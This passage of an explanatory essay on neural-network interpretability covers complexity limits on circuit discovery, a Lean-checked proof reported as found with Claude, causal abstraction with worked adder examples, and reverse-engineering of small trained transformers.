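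The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom in an apartment, however few bedrooms it has. It therefore prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. Anyone who reads the formula can see how much each bathroom adds, but participants who saw it corrected this prediction less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

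Two further experiments looked into why. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard anything about a model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes when they saw no warning, but among those who were warned, there was no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

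Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. They also considered that guessing the model's prediction might have raised people's own estimates. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the formula guessed well, so they had just written down a number that was too high. This may have contributed to the effect, but it can't fully explain it, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step.

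These participants were members of the public doing a short task for a dollar or two, and the model was a simple linear one. The researchers learned more from the formula. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, worked out which apartments the model would get wrong, and used them in the experiments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula helped the researchers, who were already looking for cases where the model would fail, but it did not lead the participants to look for them.

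### How many experiments would it take?

Even a researcher who knows what to ask and has plenty of time may have too many experiments to run. Jonas and Kording's lesion study took 3,510 tests per game, one for each transistor. But if two transistors can each do the other's job, jamming either one alone has no effect, so the researcher has to test pairs too. The chip has about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion groups of three. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ possible groups of all sizes. For 100 parts, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups, which would take 40 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second.

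A clever method might avoid most of these tests. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied when such methods can exist. They call a circuit sufficient if removing every other neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. A basic question is whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input.

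This question is NP-hard. Roughly, a fast method for answering it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. A method is "fast" here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The results depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no fast method exists.

One of these puzzles asks whether a list of people and friendships contains a group of k people who are all friends with each other. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) turns the list into a network with one neuron per person, one per friendship, and two more for the input and output. One can set the weights so that a friendship neuron is active only if both friends' neurons are, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship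 neurons are active, which is the number of friendships among k mutual friends. For k = 3, a working circuit needs at least eight neurons: three for people, three for friendships, and the input and output. The network contains a working circuit of eight neurons exactly when three of the people are all friends. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also give a fast method for finding groups of friends.

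The proof assumes that the researcher can see every weight and run any experiment without error. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had similarly concluded that for neural circuits in general, the search remains hard even with a full wiring map and complete freedom to observe and disturb the system.

Relaxing the goal often doesn't make the search easier. No fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within, say, 100 neurons of the smallest. The problem is still hard when the network has only a few layers. Looking only for tiny circuits is more manageable, but a network of 10,000 neurons has about 8 × 10¹⁷ groups of five, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 26 years.

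Other questions about the same network vary a great deal in difficulty.

| Question | Is there a fast method that always works? |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest circuit that gives the right output for one input? | No, if P ≠ NP |
| What is the smallest circuit that gives the right output for every input? | No, and checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible too |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output for this input? | No, if P ≠ NP |
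| Does the output for this input survive the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group? | Yes, if the group is small |
| Which neurons are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another? | Yes |
| Is there a working circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be essential? | Yes |

Checking a circuit on one input only requires running it, but checking it on every input is much harder, because a network that takes 100 zeros and ones has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset sometimes fail on other inputs. The XOR network and its rival were a small example, since they agreed on the four standard inputs but disagreed on fractions.

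The easy questions tend to give weaker answers. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another is quick, but a search of this kind on the 6502 microprocessor picked out transistors that tracked brightness without being directly connected to it. Finding a circuit with one essential neuron is also quick. If we remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes, the last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. A binary search can find this neuron among a million in about 20 tests, but the other neurons in the circuit may all be superfluous.

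*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy network of six components. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 when an odd number of components equal 1. The first component copies x₂. The second and third both copy x₁, and the fourth and fifth both compute the XOR of the two inputs, so each pair cancels out. The sixth is always 0. The output therefore always equals x₂.

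The smallest circuit is the first component alone. The first five components also form a circuit, but only the first is essential. The first three pass a stricter test, since removing any one of them changes the output, but removing the second and third together does not. The second and fourth form another working circuit, from which nothing can be removed, but it computes x₂ indirectly, by combining x₁ with the XOR of x₁ and x₂. A researcher who stopped at any of the larger circuits could call it "minimal" in some sense and still give an unnecessarily complicated account.

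### What a worst-case result leaves open

NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every network. The friendship network has specially chosen weights, and training might never produce anything like it. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is not very strong, since the methods might just be poor.

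People also solve NP-hard problems in practice. One can translate the question about a single input into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. SAT is NP-hard too, but programs solve it reasonably well in many real cases. Hadad and colleagues used similar tools for checking networks to find circuits in image-recognition networks that provably match the full network, within a set tolerance, over a continuous range of inputs.

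A reader may not need the smallest circuit, since one with a few superfluous neurons could still be easy to understand. A good guess about how a network works can also save much of the search. Nor does difficulty in finding the smallest explanation show that a system can't be understood. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, found that even for decision trees, which people can understand, it is hard to find the smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the tree's decision.

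The results undermine the idea that full access makes a network easy to explain. A researcher with full access can run any given experiment on the network but can't run all of them, and so still has to search for an explanation. Neuroscientists would still be glad to have such access, since without it they face the same search and many other obstacles.

### A proof with every step checked

A computer can easily check even a very long argument if every step is written out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*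 (Maier, 2026) reports that it came with a four-page note but no paper.

The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Breitner, who wrote one of these checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people use several because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

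The checks show that the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want to know which ideas made the proof work and whether they would solve other problems. Reading the code at one line per second would take about 590 eight-hour days, so it is not a practical way to find out. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a definitive mathematical exposition. Alpöge does have an outline of the route. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier setting and steered the search towards one in which two ideas could be combined. Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end.

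Others have started to map the proof's code to ideas that a mathematician could use, much as interpretability researchers map a network. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive web page, displays all 175,187 files of the proof. It uses a program to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to, and these guesses agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. The page also uses an outline by a GitHub user to show where each step in Alpöge's account seems to occur in the code, and marks each match as clear, plausible from the names and position of the files, or weak.

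The people building the proof have a large advantage over anyone studying a network, because they know what the whole proof establishes. Two of the 175,187 files contain the full claim, and the rest support it. Someone still has to read the claim carefully, because a computer can't check that it means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state it. The release also covers a family of related functions, and its claim about them applies only to zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make that claim false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. But twenty lines are few enough for experts to read and argue about, and once they agree on the meaning, they can rely on the theorem without reading the other files.

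Humphreys counted a step of the proof as relevant only if a given reader needs it in order to accept the theorem. A reader who trusts the checkers needs hardly any of the steps, so the proof's length need not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

A network has no equivalent of those twenty lines. Its training objective, such as predicting the next token, describes what its developers wanted but not which rules the network follows. Each lemma in a Lean proof has a precise statement, so a reader can use it without knowing its proof, but a weight or a neuron comes with no statement of what it contributes. One could check every step of a network's arithmetic and prove that a certain input leads to a certain output. But few people doubt the arithmetic, and the check would not show whether the output was correct or what rule had produced it.

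## What must connect low-level detail to a high-level explanation?

A record of every step in a network's arithmetic shows how an input leads to an output. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) count such a record as an explanation, even if nobody can understand it. Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain one of its classifications, someone could list the weights, the pixel values and the rule that each image goes into the most probable class, then deduce the result. More weights would make the deduction longer but no less valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes a network harder to understand without making it less explainable.

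Millière and Buckner (2024), by contrast, say in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The two papers disagree mostly about what to call an explanation, since both say that a reader needs more than the arithmetic.

Erasmus and colleagues call the missing step interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They divide an explanation into a conclusion, the facts that explain it, and the reasoning that connects them. A total interpretation changes all three. For example, an explanation of the mammogram network might refer throughout to a variable v. If an investigator finds that v stands for white tissue in the image, replacing v with "white tissue" changes the facts, the reasoning and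 the conclusion. A partial interpretation leaves some of these parts unchanged. For example, a shorter proof may reach the same conclusion from the same premises.

An interpretation is local if it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covered, and global if it covers them all. If a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, "it returns its input" is a correct local interpretation for positive numbers.

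Interpretations can also be approximate or exact. Researchers can train a decision tree to copy a network's outputs and then study the tree. A small tree may be easy to follow but inaccurate, while a tree that closely matches a useful network tends to be very large. Even an exact match may not help, because a person can understand one description but not an equivalent one, such as an English sentence but not its translation into a language they don't know.

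We can't tell from these distinctions whether an interpretation describes what happens inside the network. A decision tree could produce all the same outputs as a network through quite different steps.

### Conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that would exclude such a tree. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that could be false. The tree makes testable predictions, but its yes-or-no questions need not correspond to anything in the network.

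The condition that the explanation must be about the network excludes any other parts of the system. If a chatbot passes a sum to a separate calculator, for instance, an account of its network alone won't explain how it got the answer.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* also distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

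An explanation can meet all these conditions and still be poor, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi list further virtues for choosing between valid ones, besides the accuracy, fruitfulness and simplicity described earlier. A precise explanation rules out many possible observations. A unifying one connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated, and a lawful one appeals to general principles about networks. An explanation should also be hard to vary, so that nobody can rescue it from contrary evidence with a small patch. They define this using the score

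log P(data | E) − k(E)

where E is the explanation and k(E) measures its complexity. The explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose, with both terms in bits, that adding an exception lengthens an explanation by 20 bits but makes the data only 32 times as probable, which is a gain of 5 bits. The score falls by 15, so the exception isn't worth adding.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit-based explanations strong on testable causal claims but weak on unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and focus less on how circuits for related tasks share parts.

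### What a bridge must supply

An interpretive bridge that meets these conditions has to supply six things. A network that adds three whole numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9, is enough to illustrate them. Addition is linear, so the network can do without the max operation:

h₁ = 2(a + b)

h₂ = c

y = ½h₁ + h₂

The proposed explanation is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c.

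| A bridge must supply | For this network |
|---|---|
| Units, the parts of the network that it refers to | h₁ and h₂ |
| A mapping from activations to high-level terms | S = ½h₁ and c = h₂ |
| A claim about how the terms interact | S depends only on a and b, and the output is S + c |
| A scope of inputs | Whole numbers from 0 to 9 |
| A measured remainder | None within this scope |
| A form that a person can use | "Add the first two numbers, then add the third" |

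If someone says only that a network "adds the first two numbers first", without naming any units, nobody knows where to look for the sum. The word "feature" often causes this problem. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a part of the network, such as a direction in the activations, and for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. "The model has a curve feature" might refer to either. Philosophers call the part of the network the "vehicle" and the property it represents the "content".

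Without a mapping, the units have no definite meaning. A reader who knew that h₁ represents S, but not that its value is twice S, would take an activation of 18 to mean S = 18. When c is 3, that reader would predict an output of 21, but the network would return 12. The mapping can be less obvious than a factor of two. In a small example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a network takes two true-or-false values, and an output above zero counts as "true". Raising one activation from −0.34 to 1.34 moves the output from −1.2 to 0.48, which has the same effect as setting a variable to "true" in the matching logical model.

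A list of units and their meanings still doesn't explain how the network works. Suppose a different adder computes b + c, then adds a, and has a spare unit that holds a + b but isn't connected to the output. Someone could correctly label the spare unit "a + b" and wrongly conclude that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples, which carry information that the pond doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they interact.

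People may apply an explanation where it fails if its scope isn't stated. For example, "it returns its input" is true of the absolute-value network for positive numbers, but for an input of −1 the predicted output is −1 and the actual output is 1.

Leaving out the remainder causes trouble when someone relies on the explanation. Suppose an adder normally uses h₁ but, whenever c is 0, ignores it and uses separate copies of a and b. "Add the first two numbers, then add the third" predicts every output correctly, but editing h₁ to alter the network's sums would have no effect on the tenth of inputs where c is 0. Remainders in real networks are often larger. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Another way to measure the remainder is surprise accounting, which adds an explanation's length to the amount of behaviour it leaves surprising.

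Lastly, an explanation can be correct in every other respect and still be useless to its readers. One could write the adder's rule as logic gates that act on the binary digits of a, b and c. This version would be just as accurate, but few people would recognise it as addition.

### Intervening and translating

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the requirements for units, a mapping and a claim about interaction, to determine when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network's low-level details. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for each variable that determines its value from the others.

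An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns each high-level variable X a group of low-level variables, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that converts the group's values into a value of X. For S in the adder, the group contains only h₁, and π_S(h₁) = ½h₁. The map can simplify the network by leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, or merging several values into one, as when a range of activations counts as "true".

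Let τ be the translation of the network's whole state that results from applying these functions together. An intervention i on the network also has a translation, ω(i), which is an intervention on the algorithm. Write L(x, i) for the state of the network on input x after the intervention, and H(x, ω(i)) for the state of the algorithm after the translated intervention. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

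τ(L(x, i)) = H(x, ω(i))

for every input and every intervention that the map covers. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

For the input (1, 2, 3), h₁ is normally 6. If we set h₁ to 18 instead, the network returns ½ × 18 + 3 = 12. An h₁ of 18 translates into S = 9, and with that value the algorithm also returns 9 + 3 = 12.

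### Swapping values between inputs

Some low-level interventions have no sensible high-level translation. Setting h₁ to 17 would make S equal to 8.5, which is not the sum of any two whole numbers. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using only replacement values that the network produces when it processes another input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the original input the base and the other input the source. The paper also uses interchange interventions in training to give a network a chosen causal structure.

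*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the network computes a + b first, it gets 9 for that sum on the source input, and putting this value into the base run should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

This pair of inputs is a weak test of the explanation. Each number in the source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A network that computed b + c first would also return 12 after the swap (1 + 11), which would seem to confirm the wrong explanation. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the explanation still predicts 12, but that network would return 15 (1 + 14).

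A full test uses every ordered pair of base and source inputs. The adder has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, since an algorithm can match a network only partly.

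The claim that h₁ holds a + b scores 100% for the original adder. It scores 6.7% for a network whose h₁ holds b + c, because the outputs agree only when a − c is the same in the base and the source. A wrong explanation can thus score above zero by chance, so investigators need to know the chance level to interpret a score. The claim scores 90.7% for the adder that ignores h₁ when c is 0. That adder passes every test in which the base has a non-zero c, and 6.7% of the others. Investigators couldn't tell from the score alone that nearly all the failures have the same cause.

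Nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model, so researchers test a sample. If 1,000 random pairs all pass, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of pairs drawn the same way would fail. But if the network used a different route for one input in 10,000, a sample of that size would miss it about 90% of the time.

### Finding the sum in a real network

In a real network, the sum may not have a unit of its own. Consider an adder with the following units:

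h₁ = 2(a + b) − c

h₂ = (a + b) + 2c

y = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 5

Each unit mixes a + b with c. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping only h₁ gives an output of 7.8 and swapping only h₂ gives 13.2, but the explanation predicts 12. The combination 2h₁ + h₂ always equals 5(a + b), and 2h₂ − h₁ always equals 5c. Changing the first combination to its source value while keeping the second at its base value makes both units 15 and the output 12.

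*Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such directions automatically. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts a set of directions until swapping the activations along them has the effect the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to Llama, a large language model, and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. Barez and colleagues note that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network to a chosen algorithm, so researchers have to restrict the kind of mapping they allow.

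*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers from 1 to 10. By a given layer, the model might have added none of them, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. The paper measures interchange intervention accuracy for each possibility at each layer. It uses the task to illustrate the problem of explanations that are only partly faithful, and proposes combining several algorithms instead of choosing one.

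In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues tried the approach on a harder task, in which two networks had to classify whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of unseen examples right, and an older type of network got 46%. They hypothesized that the better network compared matching parts of the two sentences, such as their objects, and combined the results in a tree. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed this structure, but revealed no sign of it in the older network.

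Geiger and colleagues present this as a reply to Lillicrap and Kording, who doubted that anyone could give a high-level account of a complex network. It shows that such an account can be partly right about a trained network with many layers. But the researchers started with an unusually good hypothesis, because an algorithm with the same tree structure had generated the correct answers. Nobody has a comparable algorithm to propose for most of what a chatbot does.

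### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Researchers often use simpler tests than interchange interventions. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a part of a network, using a measure of performance M:

necessity = 1 − M(part replaced) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(original)

Here "replaced" means held at a reference value, such as zero or the part's average. The table applies these tests to three units that someone might claim hold a + b. M is the share of the 1,000 sums that the network gets right. A probe is a separate model trained to read a quantity from the activations.

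| Test | Unit that holds a + b and feeds the output | Unit that holds b + c and feeds the output | Spare unit that holds a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read a + b exactly? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Necessity, with the unit held at its average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, with all other units held at 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 100% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Only the interchange test picks out the correct claim. The probe can't distinguish a unit that the network uses from a spare one. The necessity and sufficiency scores show that a unit matters but not what it represents, so they can't distinguish a network that adds a and b first from one that adds b and c first. The scores also depend on the reference value. Holding the first unit at 0 instead of its average, 9, would raise its necessity from 0.90 to 0.99, because a + b equals 9 in a tenth of inputs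 but 0 in only a hundredth.

These differences match three criteria for representation that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes from Harding. A pattern of activations represents something only if the pattern carries information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the pattern misrepresent it. Probes test for information, and ablations test for use. An interchange intervention tests for misrepresentation by making the network give the output that would be right if the first two numbers added up to 9, when they actually add up to 3.

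Another test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7) both have a + b = 3, so replacing the first input's h₁ with the second's should leave the first input's output at 6. If h₁ held b + c instead, the output would become 11. A spare unit would also pass this test, because changing it never affects the output, so investigators also need swaps that should change the output.

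A part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. For example, jamming certain transistors in the 6502 microprocessor stopped all three games. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure specificity, by dividing the effect that changing a part has on the target behaviour by the change's total effect on that behaviour and a set of others.

"Completeness" has two meanings in this literature. For Barez and colleagues, it means how much of the behaviour an account captures. When the account is a reconstruction of some activations, one measure puts the reconstruction into the network in place of the originals and calculates

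(loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

Suppose the original loss is 2, ablation raises it to 6, and the reconstruction gives 2.4. The score is then 3.6/4, or 90%. If a more destructive ablation raises the loss to 10, the score becomes 7.6/8, or 95%, although the reconstruction is no better.

A circuit is complete if it and the whole network respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. Suppose an adder has a backup copy of h₁ that takes over if h₁ fails. A circuit made of h₁ and h₂ can do all the sums alone, so it is sufficient. But removing h₁ breaks the circuit but not the network, so the circuit is incomplete. Researchers usually can't test every combination of parts because there are too many. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a circuit should also be minimal, with no unnecessary parts, and that one circuit cannot always be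 faithful, complete and minimal at once.

### What the tests leave to judgement

A perfect score on interchange interventions doesn't show that an explanation is at a useful level. The network is itself a causal model, so a full copy of it is an exact abstraction of the original, but the copy explains nothing to a reader. At the other extreme, a causal model can have nothing between the input and the output, such as "it returns a + b + c", which is exactly true of the adder but doesn't describe how it works. Both models would score 100%, as would the account in terms of S.

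Williams and colleagues think there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and an event that is simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues argue that the best division depends on whether a researcher wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Some divisions are still better than others. Someone who wants to change how the adder treats a and b needs to know about S, and an account in terms of b + c would mislead them about the original network.

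Choosing a level is harder when researchers have only a low-level explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that such explanations may be difficult or even impossible to convert into higher-level ones, though it calls this limit surmountable. It compares the problem to one in physics, where nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. Causal abstraction can test a proposed high-level account, but it doesn't supply one. Converting in stages may help, but the errors can add up. If one account matches the network in 90% of cases and a higher-level account matches the first in 90% of cases, the higher-level account might match the network in only 80%.

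How precise an explanation must be and which inputs it must cover also depend on what people want from it. A swap that produces 12.3 instead of 12 counts as a success only if we round the output. A test on sums of single digits can't show whether the explanation holds for larger numbers, or whether single digits were the right inputs to study.

Testing the network alone cannot show whether people can use an explanation, so researchers also have to test people. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour and, separately, how much it helps them fix the model's errors. In the study of apartment prices, seeing the simple formula helped people predict the model's output but not correct its mistakes, so both are worth measuring.

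## Can even a small network be explained completely?

The adders in the previous section were easy to explain because a person had chosen their weights. Even a tiny network can be hard to explain when its weights come from training. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to explain what networks do, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. It also tried hard to understand one with 432 weights, without success.

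Three years earlier, another group had reported fully reverse-engineering a network with more than 200,000 weights. The two groups had different ideas of what a full explanation is, and the earlier group's idea is easier to grasp.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returning the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, so the answer is 7. The main network had a single layer with 512 neurons in its MLP, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

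Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and give each number n the angle 2πkn/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and 113 brings the angle back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

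where w = 2πk/113, along with a similar identity for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With only one frequency, the correct answer might score only slightly higher than a wrong one. If the frequency k is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

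Both the weights and interventions on the network supported the explanation. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to reconstruct the weights leading from the neurons to the outputs almost exactly. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the outputs that the explanation left out were, if anything, making performance worse.

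The explanation also accounts for grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined copies of the network saved earlier in training and measured how much each relied on the five frequencies. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network did well on new pairs. The sudden improvement came while training was removing the memorised answers.

Part of the network remained unexplained. A simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but not in the other 79. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP computes but not how its neurons compute it, which left that layer a black box. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) nevertheless calls the algorithm for modular addition "fully reverse-engineered". However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract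 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that different training settings can lead to different algorithms.

### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried a stricter test. They tried to use an explanation of a network to prove that it has at least a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

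The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as a 45.

We can prove a network's accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on every sequence. Understanding makes the proof shorter because one check can cover many sequences. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if one of these networks is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. A proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

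| Proof | Operations needed | Numbers the explanation leaves open | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

This measures understanding by how short the proof is and how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use such proofs to assess any mechanistic explanation, however they found it. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

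But a poor guarantee doesn't always mean poor understanding. The shortest proof in the table would have guaranteed only 34.9% without a better method of combining worst cases, even though its explanation of the network would have been the same.

The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors add up. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

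### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC funded that work but doesn't expect such proofs to be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, although that is the natural guess. ARC instead assumes that there is no structure until someone points some out, and makes its best guess on that basis. Its estimates for the networks that find the largest of four numbers were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

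A mechanistic estimate predicts some quantity, such as a network's accuracy, by deducing it from the network's structure. The usual alternative is random sampling, which means running the network on some random inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of the first 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing known about the network connects those 100 inputs to the other 924, so the estimated average for the others stays at 0. To raise the estimate, someone would have to find out from the weights why the network keeps returning 1.

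One way ARC judges mechanistic estimates is to compare their errors with those of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The other is surprise accounting, which uses the formula

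total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. Seeing a fair coin land heads gives 1 bit of surprise, and so does any observation about the network that was equally likely to go the other way.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always returns "true". There are 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation the total surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR of two random values is true three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total is 107. The bottom half of the circuit also computes the exact opposite of the top half. Checking this takes another 22 bits, for 22 matching pairs of features in the two halves. Either a statement or its opposite must be true, so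 no surprise remains and the total falls to 23 bits.

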